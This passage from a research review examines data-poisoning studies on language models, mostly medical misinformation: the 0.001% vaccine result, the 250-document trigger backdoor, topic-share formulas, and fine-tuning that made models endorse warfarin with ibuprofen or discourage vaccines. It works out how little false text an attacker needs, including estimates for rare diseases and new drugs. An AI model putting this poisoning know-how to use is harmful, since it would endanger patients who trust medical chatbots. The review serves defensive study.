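where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harmful passages in the clean and the poisoned model. The value of z follows from the P value and is 1.77 for a one-tailed test, the kind that the supplement describes for the group's attempts at repair. A rise from 6.7% to 7.0% would need about 39,000 passages from each model, and the group read hundreds. A rise from 2.2% to 7.0% would need only about 120. The figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, or about five more harmful passages in every hundred.

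The meaning of the 7% figure is less clear. If it is the same model's total rate, the clean model wrote harmful text in only a little over 2% of passages, and poisoning roughly tripled the rate. A clean rate of about 2% would be surprisingly low for such a small model, although a passage can be wrong without being harmful. The 7% could also come from another model, such as one with 1.3 billion parameters, or it could be an increase that TechSpot mistook for a total. The supplement, the abstract and the news accounts do not give the clean model's rate, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

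How serious the result is depends on the baseline rate of harmful passages. If the baseline was 2%, a rise of about five percentage points would mean that most of the harmful passages came from the poison. If it was 20%, the same rise would be a modest worsening of a model already too unreliable to consult about vaccines. The P value is compatible with both baselines, since a rise from 20% to 24.8% would need about 470 passages per model to produce it, which is also in the hundreds.

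### How certain the low-dose result is

A P value of 0.038 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 10 percentage points if the test was one-tailed, or about 0.3 to 9.3 if it was two-tailed. Either way, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The group also tested several doses, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive, so a single result at this level is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only test.

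For the same reason, doses below 0.001% may still be harmful. That is the lowest dose at which the group found a significant difference by reading hundreds of passages. Detecting an increase of one point would require reading many times more, so the group could easily have missed a smaller effect at a lower dose.

The calculation also includes only the chance variation that comes from the passages, but two models trained on the same text can differ. Training begins from random weights and presents the text in random order, and both depend on a starting number called the seed. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on the same truthful statements with three different seeds, and its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge ranged from 61.1% to 73.3%. They were training a finished model further on a small, narrow set of texts, and training on a hundred billion varied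 tokens probably gives more stable results. Still, a 4.8-point gap between one poisoned model and one clean model could be partly due to chance.

The experiments at higher doses make it less likely that chance explains everything. The group reports more harm from the models poisoned at 0.5% and 1%, and a real effect at those doses would probably not disappear completely at lower ones. But those doses were 500 to 1,000 times higher, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size at 0.001%. On the published evidence, it seems likely that a million false tokens made this model somewhat worse on vaccines, but how much worse is very uncertain. The claim in the subtitle of Tangermann's article that it is "incredibly easy to catastrophically poison" a large language model goes well beyond this evidence.

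### Harm on concepts that were not attacked

Control concepts show whether poisoning also affects medical subjects the attacker didn't target. It apparently did in these experiments, since TechSpot reports that the poisoned models generated more harmful content on those subjects too.

This may happen because a false article about one drug also mentions diseases, side effects and rival drugs, so it can introduce errors about concepts the attacker never chose. The model may also learn a more general pattern, for example that medical texts often recommend the opposite of standard practice, which could affect any medical topic.

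At 1% poisoning, part of the harm could also come from the style and variety of the training text rather than its accuracy. A poisoned model at that level was trained on 314 million tokens written by GPT-3.5, many of them several times over, while the clean model was trained on text from The Pile in their place. A matched control would have been trained on the same number of accurate GPT-3.5 articles on the same concepts, but the supplement describes only an unpoisoned baseline. This hardly matters at 0.001%, because a million tokens are too few to change a model's general style.

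Tian and Rizoiu did use a matched control when they trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model's score on the broad knowledge test fell by 8.0 points, but a version trained on matching text with the correct location lost only about 0.2 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. Their training was much narrower than that of Alber and colleagues, so general forgetting was more likely. The spread of harm in The Pile experiments may well be real, but nobody has yet separated it from the effect of the writing style.

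Other results from Tian and Rizoiu do support the idea that false training causes errors nobody planted. They trained some models on false statements about capital cities and others on true ones. In each test game, a model answered yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. For Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, the rule picked the right city in 61.7% of games when the model had been trained on false capitals, compared with 88.1% for the matched version trained on true ones. Choices of the planted city rose by only 10.3 percentage points, so most of the additional errors were other wrong cities. These results show that damage can extend beyond the planted answer. They don't show that it reaches subjects the false text never dealt with, because all of the errors concerned countries whose capitals the researchers had changed.

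If poisoning does affect answers on other subjects, checking only the suspected subject would understate an attack's harm. But the evidence for this spread comes from doses of 0.5% and 1%. The vaccine experiments tested only answers about vaccines, so they don't show whether a dose of 0.001% affects other subjects.

### From these models to a medical chatbot

The models in these experiments had only learned to continue documents, whereas the chatbots patients use have also gone through instruction tuning. An opening such as a vaccine's name followed by "dangers" could begin a forum post as easily as a leaflet. Fine-tuned models might repeat less of the false text because they have learned to answer in a particular way, but what they do repeat might do more harm, since users are more likely to trust a direct answer. Alber and colleagues note that results may differ for instruction-tuned models,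 though they say this about their attempts to repair the models.

The effect of model size is also unclear. A larger model can retain more details from its training text, including both accurate details that contradict the false articles and false details that it has read only once. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger because they used only two model sizes, which also differed in training length and in the doses reported.

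Carew considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The Pile contains an unusually large amount of medical research, and accurate papers may have counteracted some of the false articles. In a corpus drawn mostly from the open web, the same number of false tokens might make up a larger share of the text on a medical subject and do more damage. This is plausible, but confirming it would take another experiment.

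### Independent tests

The citation index Scopus lists 148 citations of the paper by Alber and colleagues, but there seems to be no published replication of the medical experiment at any model size, and no detailed published critique. Later papers mostly cite the result at 0.001% without examining it further.

The closest independent test comes from Graf and colleagues, who also trained models from scratch with false or biased text at 0.001%. They studied preferences within three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference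 would score 50%.

The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 52.5% after clean training and 63.7% at a poison rate of 0.001%, an increase of 11.2 percentage points. The increase was 18.7 points at 0.01% and 19.0 at 0.1%. All five model sizes shifted in the direction the attacker intended at every dose, which would be unlikely if the differences were due to chance. After instruction tuning, only 2.3 points of the 11.2-point increase remained.

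This result, from a different corpus and a different measure, supports the claim that a poison rate of 0.001% can change a model, but it doesn't confirm the medical result. A preference between two carmakers is easier to shift than a well-documented fact, because the rest of the corpus contains no settled answer that contradicts the poison. The test questions also had the same format as the planted ones, whereas the medical openings looked nothing like a research article. The 11.2 points here can't be compared with the 4.8 points in the vaccine experiment, because the first figure counts changes in which answer is more probable and the second counts harmful passages the model wrote.

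The amount of repetition also differed. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 52 billion tokens for the largest model. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, about 520,000 of those tokens came from only 40 short texts. If each text had around 50 tokens, it appeared about 260 times during training.

The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, was trained on only about 2.6 billion tokens, so at the same rate about 26,000 of them were planted. Its score rose by 3.0 points, compared with 11.2 for the largest. The larger model may have been easier to influence, or its score may have risen more only because it was trained on twenty times as many planted tokens.

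## How much false text is needed

Researchers state the amount of false text needed to change a model either as a percentage of the training corpus or as a number of documents. The two are interchangeable for a single corpus but lead to very different forecasts for a larger one. A fixed percentage amounts to more documents as the corpus grows, so it gives a higher estimate of the false text needed than a fixed number of documents does.

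### Converting percentages into documents

The conversion is

number of articles = poison rate × tokens in the corpus ÷ tokens per article

The table applies this to a poison rate of 0.001%, the lowest at which Alber and colleagues found harm. The last column gives the poison rate for the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to install a trigger.

| Size of corpus | False tokens at 0.001% | Articles of 500 tokens | Poison rate of 250 documents |
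|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million | 5,200 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 20 million | 40,000 | 0.000021% |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 59 million | 118,000 | 0.0000071% |

For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, an attacker would need 118,000 articles if the effect depends on the percentage of false text, and 250 documents if it depends on the number of false documents. Writing 118,000 articles would cost less than $250 at the price per article that Alber and colleagues paid, but getting that many past crawlers and filters would be much harder than getting 250 past them.

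We can't tell from the vaccine experiment which forecast is right, because Alber and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter models on a single amount of text. In that experiment, "0.001%" and "2,000 articles" describe the same amount of false text. Their estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 assumes that the same percentage would have the same effect in a larger corpus.

### Experiments with a fixed number of documents

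In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the size of the model and the corpus. The group came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

The group trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data for each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size. They ran each setup with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

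To teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger, the group built each poisoned document from a scrap of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the output:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ))

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The group counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

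The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents produced a final rise in perplexity of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four models, and their curves largely overlapped. The models also began producing gibberish after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, roughly 150 to 250 for the smallest model and 100 to 125 for the two largest, so larger models needed slightly fewer, if anything.

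The experiments tested only three doses, so they can show only that the number of documents needed is roughly constant. That number was between 100 and 250 in every model, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest model's standard 12 billion tokens and the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training text, the number would have grown by a factor of about 22, which the results clearly rule out.

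In the main runs, however, the larger models were also trained on more text. A larger model learns more from each example, which might have offset the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text partly tested this by varying the clean text fourfold for a model of the same size. The attack still worked after about the same number of poisoned documents.

To test the switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a copy saved midway through and mixed in poisoned samples at rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on the rate. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

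Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each of them less effective. With batches of 1,024 samples, all poisoned, the attack needed four batches, or about 4,100 samples, to work well. A model updates its weights only once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of updates on poisoned text for the attack to work. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a corpus may therefore be as effective as several thousand concentrated in a few batches.

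It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens, because all the gibberish documents were of broadly similar length. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer. The company also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, since the experiments used simple triggers with low stakes.

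### What a false medical claim competes with

Adding clean text to a corpus dilutes a false claim about vaccines, because some of the added text is about vaccines, but it does not weaken a trigger that occurs only in the poisoned documents.

The topic share captures this difference. Let f be the poison rate, and let t be the fraction of the corpus that is sound text on the same subject. A corpus of T tokens then contains fT false tokens and tT sound ones on the subject, so the topic share is

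s = fT / (fT + tT) = f / (f + t)

The value of t is zero for a trigger phrase, so s is 100% at any poison rate. But t varies widely among medical subjects. The next table uses invented figures for a corpus of 100 billion tokens and false articles of 500 tokens each.

| Subject (illustration only) | Sound text | Topic share with 2,000 false articles | False articles for a 10% share | False articles for a 50% share |
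|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vaccine | 100 million tokens (t = 0.1%) | 1% | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| Less common treatment | 1 million tokens (t = 0.001%) | 50% | 220 | 2,000 |
| Rare disease | 100,000 tokens (t = 0.0001%) | 91% | 22 | 200 |

The poison rate in the third column is 0.001% in every row. Solving the formula for the number of false articles, N, gives

N = (s / (1 − s)) × A / L

where A is the number of sound tokens on the subject and L is the length of a false article. The size of the whole corpus has dropped out. For a topic share of one half, an attacker needs as many false tokens as there are sound ones, however much unrelated text surrounds them.

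The percentage and the fixed number could both be right if the number of false articles needed depends on how much other text covers the same topic. The amount of text about a common vaccine probably grows roughly in proportion to the corpus. In a corpus twenty times larger, an attacker would then need about twenty times as many false articles, which is a fixed percentage. But if only a few dozen pages about a drug exist anywhere, enlarging the crawl soon adds no more of them, and the number of false articles needed would stop growing.

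The formula leaves out the minimum amount of exposure that a model apparently needs, in addition to a high share. In the trigger experiments, 100 documents failed even though they made up all the text containing the trigger. The formula also ignores that developers may repeat sources they trust, as the makers of The Pile did with PubMed, and each repetition should count towards t.

The kind of error matters too. In the larger of Krestnikov's mathematics models, which had up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of probability on the correct answer fell from about 55% to about 43% when the wrong answers in the corpus followed a rule that the models could learn. The topic share was 50% throughout.

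The false share of a topic's text also depends on how broadly the topic is defined. About 4.5% of documents in The Pile mention at least one of 60 medical concepts, an average of 0.075% per concept if no document mentions two. If vaccines had that much coverage, a poison rate of 0.001% would make about 1.3% of vaccine text false. The vaccine experiment found about five more harmful passages in every hundred, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true rise could be only one. The rise may also exceed 1.3% because many of the test openings were about side effects and dangers, and false articles probably made up a larger share of the text on those subjects than of all vaccine text.

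### Experiments with false claims and no trigger

Graf and colleagues varied both the poison rate and the model size without using a trigger, so their results can be used to compare how well the poison rate and the number of planted tokens predict the effect. Their 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens. The preference for the attacker's choice rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, respectively. These increases were similar despite a tenfold difference in poison rate, so the number of planted tokens was a much better predictor.

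A second pair of models fits this pattern less well. A model with 150 million parameters shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 planted tokens, and one with 1.3 billion shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000. The difference could come from some dilution in the larger corpus or from noise. Either way, the amount of planted text needed could still grow with the corpus for a well-documented medical fact, even if it is nearly constant for preferences between carmakers.

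Tian and Rizoiu controlled how much true text competed with the false text. They further trained small Qwen2.5 models on a set of statements that included 465 true ones about the capital of each of 11 countries. They added between 100 and 1,000 false statements per country, which gave topic shares of 18% to 68%. They measured preference for the false capital on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the model scores both capitals equally. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.17 at the lowest dose to 0.61 at the highest, while models trained on extra true statements stayed below 0.1. The preference roughly followed the topic share, but part of the agreement may be coincidence because the two scales measure different things.

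The models' choices changed more abruptly. With 500 false statements per country, or 52% of the text on the topic, the false capital scored higher than the true one in 54.5% of direct comparisons. With 1,000, or 68% of the text, it scored higher in all of them. A model that scores the false answer only slightly higher on every question will still choose it every time, so a modest majority of false text can make nearly all the answers wrong.

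A smaller amount of false text can raise the probability of a falsehood without making it the model's usual answer. In a separate run with 999 false statements spread over all the countries, the probability of the false answer's first token rose from below 1% to about 13%, but the models did not write a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random might still give such an answer occasionally.

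Far fewer false statements were enough when no true ones contradicted them. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 false statements per country, after which it named the false capital for 11 of 12 countries. The same model had been split almost evenly between true and false when they trained it on 500 false statements and 465 true ones. The training settings and tests also differed, so the lack of true statements may not explain the whole difference.

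These models had already finished pretraining when they were trained on large amounts of false text. False statements made up about 21% of all training tokens at 500 per country and 35% at 1,000. The topic shares given here don't include what the models had learned about the correct capitals in pretraining, which the recent text evidently outweighed. The same shares might have a different effect in pretraining, where true and false text are mixed together over a long period.

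Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation, Facebook posts that reported more than 180 arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 on suspicion of lighting fires deliberately. The researchers further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the resulting models, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. In one run with only 25 passages, it appeared in 6 of 12 answers, about as often as in the matching run with 100. A single run can't establish that 25 passages are as effective as 100, but it suggests that a few dozen may be enough on a narrow subject.

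Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, chose ten pairs of subjects, each matching a well-known subject with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip companies Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts in which they changed one detail, such as a founding year. After 200 false samples, the rate of wrong answers about that detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known subjects and 53.6 for the obscure ones.

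The gap remained when Peng and colleagues mixed in 49 or 99 parts of clean text for every part of false text. The clean text came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles, so it reduced the poison rate but probably added little about the companies. If the topic-share account is right, such text should offer little protection. Peng and colleagues themselves suggest that the gap arises because a model keeps several overlapping copies of a familiar fact and links it to many related ones, so some of that knowledge survives an attack.

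Repeating one error did more damage than varying the errors. At 200 samples and 99 parts of clean text, consistent errors raised the rate of wrong answers by about 33% more than randomly placed errors did for well-known subjects, and by 65% more for obscure ones. Peng and colleagues reason that samples that repeat the same false claim all push the model's weights in the same direction, while varied errors largely cancel out. The 2,000 varied vaccine articles may therefore overstate how much false text a single repeated claim would need.

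It is still unclear how model size affects susceptibility to poisoning. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the rise in wrong answers was 37% larger in smaller models than in larger ones for well-known subjects, and 64% larger for obscure ones. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were more susceptible.

### Rare diseases, new drugs and less-used languages

These results suggest that in medicine, the number of false documents needed may depend mainly on how much accurate text exists about the same narrow subject. No published medical experiment seems to have tested this by planting the same number of false articles in corpora of different sizes.

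If the hypothesis is right, training text about much of medicine is easier to poison than training text about vaccines. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe training text as following a steep power law, in which a few subjects appear constantly and most appear rarely. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, write that rare information is especially common in biomedical knowledge. For the invented rare disease in the table above, 200 false articles would match the amount of accurate text, which is close to the 250 documents that installed a trigger.

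The harm may be smaller than this calculation implies. The 22 articles that would give a topic share of 10% might be too few for a model to learn anything from. Models also tend to be unreliable on rare subjects already, so poisoning may sometimes replace one wrong answer with another. The new answer could still be worse for patients, because an attacker can choose a dangerous error and have the model repeat it consistently.

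New drugs would be most exposed around their approval, when little has been written about them beyond trial reports, official labels and news. A false claim published then could make up a large share of the text about the drug in the next model's training data. That share would fall as accurate text accumulated in later corpora, unless other websites had copied the claim.

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web in languages with little text online. If a language has a thousandth as much accurate text about a vaccine as English does, then by the formula, a thousandth as many false articles would reach the same topic share. But a multilingual model may apply what it learned in English to questions in other languages. Accurate English text would then also compete with the false articles, and the formula would overstate the danger.

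A direct test would add equal numbers of false articles about a common disease and a rare one to training corpora of several sizes. Control models would be trained on the same corpora, with accurate articles in the same style replacing the false ones. The hypothesis predicts that enlarging the corpus would weaken the effect of the false articles much more for the common disease than for the rare one.

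## Poisoning a model that is already trained

Most organisations that want a medical chatbot adapt a finished model, because pretraining a large one costs too much. Poisoning this later training might be harder, because the false text has to override what the model already learned about medicine from its original corpus. But the new training sets are small, so a modest number of false items can make up a large part of them, and no further training on the original corpus follows to correct them.

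### Continued pretraining on true and false answers

Churina and colleagues tested whether continued pretraining can replace facts that a model has already learned. They paired each well-established fact with a plausible false answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The false answers came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers checked them. They then wrote many short passages about each fact, some with the true answer and the others with the false one. The passages imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum comments and academic papers.

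The full collection covers 212 facts, but the group used only 52 of them to save computing time. The facts come from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and few are medical. The group trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on the passages once, in nearly 12,000 steps of four passages each, or about 900 passages per fact.

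The researchers asked for each fact in ten formats, including direct questions, multiple choice and sentences to complete. They sorted the answers into correct ones, planted falsehoods, and ambiguous ones that matched neither. They also measured how strongly the 3-billion-parameter model favoured the true answer at its last step of processing.

| False share of the passages | Answers that gave the planted falsehood (all model sizes) | Average lead of the true answer in the last layer (3 billion parameters) |
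|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper's abstract, the rate was over 55% when 50% to 100% of the training text was false, but in the detailed results only the two highest shares of false text reached that level.

The share of ambiguous answers stayed at about 25% to 35% at most doses, so poisoning mainly replaced correct answers with false ones. Churina and colleagues conclude that the models did not simply become less certain. Among the unambiguous answers, the false share was fairly close to the false share of the passages. When 10% of the passages were false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so 11% of its unambiguous answers were false. At 50%, the reported ranges imply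 a figure between 36% and 51%. This is roughly what we would expect if the model mostly reproduced the frequencies in its most recent training text and its earlier training had only a small effect.

The result at 10% is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. For every false passage about a fact, the models also trained on nine true ones, which would have strengthened the correct answer. Some of the 5–9% may also be mistakes the models would have made without poisoning.

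Larger models can also learn false facts this way. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements about each country's capital. When the researchers directly compared the true and false capitals, every model favoured the false one in at least 95.8% of cases. The largest model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so this isn't evidence about the biggest commercial systems.

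The ability to recognise artificial text does not seem to protect a model either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts by training models on invented documents. Before this training, a Llama model rated the documents in many subject areas as very likely machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers.

### Sudden flips

Churina and colleagues saved copies of the models during training and tested each copy. The share of questions on which a model favoured the false answer stayed level for long periods and then jumped. When all the passages were false, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, by which time the model had trained on an average of only 77 passages per fact.

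The group suggests that a planted association stays hidden until the model has trained on enough false text, and then takes over quickly. A simpler explanation is that the test records only which of two answers is more probable, so a gradual change in the probabilities doesn't affect the result until the two cross. Suppose the true answer starts with a lead of 3.0 and loses 0.5 of it every thousand steps. The test would show no change for 6,000 steps, and then the result would flip. If many facts have similar leads, they will flip at about the same time. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, too, the average preference changed much more gradually than the models' choices did.

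Under either explanation, a developer who tests a model halfway through an update and finds the right answers can't assume that the rest of the update is safe. Measuring the right answer's lead over the false one would give an earlier warning than checking the answer alone.

The amount of false text needed also depends on the training settings. Churina and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.0001, at least 20 times as high as Tian and Rizoiu used for their small Qwen2.5 models in the main capital experiments. A higher rate makes each passage change the weights more. Churina and colleagues' corpus also contained only passages about the 52 facts, whereas a hospital updating a model would probably use a broad collection of guidelines and papers. The lowest share of false text they tested was 10%, while a million false tokens would make up 0.85% of the set of clinical guidelines described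 earlier.

### Where in the model the answer changes

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, 36 of them in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and passes on an altered version. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each token that could come next. When the true and false answers are each a single token, the difference between their scores equals the log-likelihood difference ΔLL described earlier.

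The last column of the table above gives this difference for the first token of each answer. A difference of −1.5 means the false token is about 4.5 times as probable as the true one, and −7.3 means it is almost 1,500 times as probable.

Churina and colleagues also applied the final conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. They compared the scores for the two answers at every layer to see how an answer develops. When at least half of the passages were false, the preference for the falsehood appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. When asked which animal runs fastest, for example, a poisoned model scored "cheetah" above "tiger" until about layer 28, then scored "tiger" much higher. On a question about zebras, though, the preference switched to the false answer as early as layer 9.

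The group infers that the model still retrieves the correct fact but doesn't carry it through to the answer. This is possible, but the logit lens can't establish it. The conversion is designed for the output of the last layer, so it may be inaccurate for earlier hidden states. In the middle layers, the difference averaged near zero but varied widely between questions. The false fact may have had no effect there, or the conversion may have failed to detect it.

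A second technique, activation patching, changes the hidden states and measures the effect. The researchers gave the same question to a clean model and a poisoned one. At one chosen layer, they replaced the poisoned model's hidden state for the last token of the question with the clean model's, then ran the poisoned model's remaining layers. If the poisoned model now favoured the true answer, they counted the answer as rescued.

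Patching corrected up to 56.8% of the poisoned answers. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and in layers near the end of the smallest model. Replacing three neighbouring layers at once worked no better than replacing the best single layer.

The method partly explains this pattern. A hidden state from the last layer of a clean model already contains nearly everything that determines the next token, so copying it into the poisoned model is close to copying the answer. Late patches would tend to work best no matter where the false fact was stored. The failures are harder to explain, and they suggest that the damage isn't confined to one place. Patching is useful for research but not as a repair, because anyone who has the clean model's hidden states could use the clean model instead.

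The paper is also unclear about which answers are hardest to correct by patching. Churina and colleagues write that patching helped less when a model favoured the falsehood more strongly. But they report a correlation of −0.74 between the true answer's initial lead and the improvement from patching, which would mean that the most strongly poisoned answers tended to improve the most. Patching may still have restored the true answer less often in those cases, because the falsehood started with a larger lead.

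### False explanations and damage to other abilities

Churina and colleagues also prompted poisoned models to explain their answers. After 100 to 300 training steps, the models produced fluent explanations for false answers. In one explanation, helium had the atomic number 4 because it had four protons, when it actually has two. A patient or doctor could find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with a coherent explanation. After about 1,000 steps, the models still produced the false answers, but the explanations were often replaced by repetitive or irrelevant text.

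That decline shows that the training damaged more than the chosen facts, but the false passages may not have caused it. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, the original 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529, and the poisoned versions averaged between 0.367 and 0.408. A clean control, trained on the same schedule without false passages, had lost about 0.15 to 0.17 by late in its training. That puts it at 0.36 to 0.38, no better than the poisoned versions. The narrow training text is therefore the more likely cause, although the researchers attribute the drop to the poison and describe the control's loss as modest.

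The planted answers partly carried over to Russian. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, correct answers became rarer during training, as they did in English. But the Russian answers were more often ambiguous than the English ones, and less often the planted falsehood. A medical falsehood in English text might therefore make a model's answers in other languages less reliable, even if the model doesn't repeat it exactly.

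Churina and colleagues also report larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, whereas Peng and colleagues had found that obscure facts are easier to change than well-known ones. The newer result shows that familiarity alone doesn't protect a fact, but it is weak evidence against the earlier finding because few of the 52 facts tested were truly obscure.

These results may not carry over to medicine. Most of the facts tested have a single short answer that nobody disputes, such as the capital of France. Medical advice often depends on the patient, and a falsehood can exaggerate a real risk without contradicting any single fact. In the experiments, a few hundred passages could overwrite a simple fact in a small model when most of the new text about that fact repeated the falsehood. The experiments did not measure how much false text it would take to change a model's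 advice on a treatment.

### Fine-tuning on harmful advice about hospital patients

There is direct medical evidence on poisoning through fine-tuning. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used patient notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes to an average of 696 tokens, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

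The attacks had three aims: to make a model advise patients against the COVID-19 vaccine, to make it recommend ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (which raises the risk of serious bleeding), and to make it order unnecessary ultrasounds, X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For each note and each aim, GPT-4 wrote one normal answer and one harmful answer. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned separate versions of each model on the normal and the harmful answers.

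The study also tested malicious instructions given to a model when it answers, which isn't data poisoning. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models received the same ordinary questions as the clean ones, without a trigger phrase, so a doctor asking about a patient in the usual way could have received the harmful advice.

The table shows how often each model made a recommendation after fine-tuning on normal answers and after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

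| Model | Vaccine: clean | Vaccine: poisoned | Dangerous drug pair: clean | Dangerous drug pair: poisoned | MRI: clean | MRI: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 21.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% | 18.9% | 83.6% |
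| Llama-2 13B | 93.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 80.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% | 23.9% | 90.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 85.1% | 16.4% | 81.1% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% | 28.4% | 87.1% |

The last MRI figure comes from an earlier version of the study, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*. The figure is 7.06% in the journal version, which must be a misprint because it is far outside its confidence interval of 82% to 91%.

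Of the 200 test patients, the clean version of GPT-4o recommended the dangerous drug pair to about one and the poisoned version to about 120. The 95% confidence interval for the poisoned version's rate is 53% to 67%, so random variation in which patients were tested can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so the effect was not limited to one hospital's notes.

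Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o resisted the attacks on vaccines and drugs somewhat better than GPT-4, but it recommended MRI scans more often after poisoning. Llama-3.3 70B recommended the dangerous drug pair more often than any version of Llama-2. Size also gave little protection, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 was almost as easy to corrupt as the 7-billion-parameter version. These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones.

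The effect on scans looks smaller in some cases because the clean models already recommended many scans. Clean GPT-4o recommended a CT scan for 75.0% of patients and the poisoned version for 92.0%, a rise of 17 points. The rise for MRI was 51.5 points.

The percentages do not measure whether the recommendations were medically right. Not recommending a vaccine can be reasonable for a patient with a severe illness or a weak immune system, and the untouched models gave such reasons. But Yang and colleagues found clearly dangerous advice in the manipulated answers, including recommendations of ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

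### Why the clean fine-tuned models matter

Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 86.6% of patients after fine-tuning on normal answers, but for only 2.5% after fine-tuning on harmful ones, a difference of 84 percentage points. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would understate the effect of the harmful answers, because the original recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of patients before any fine-tuning.

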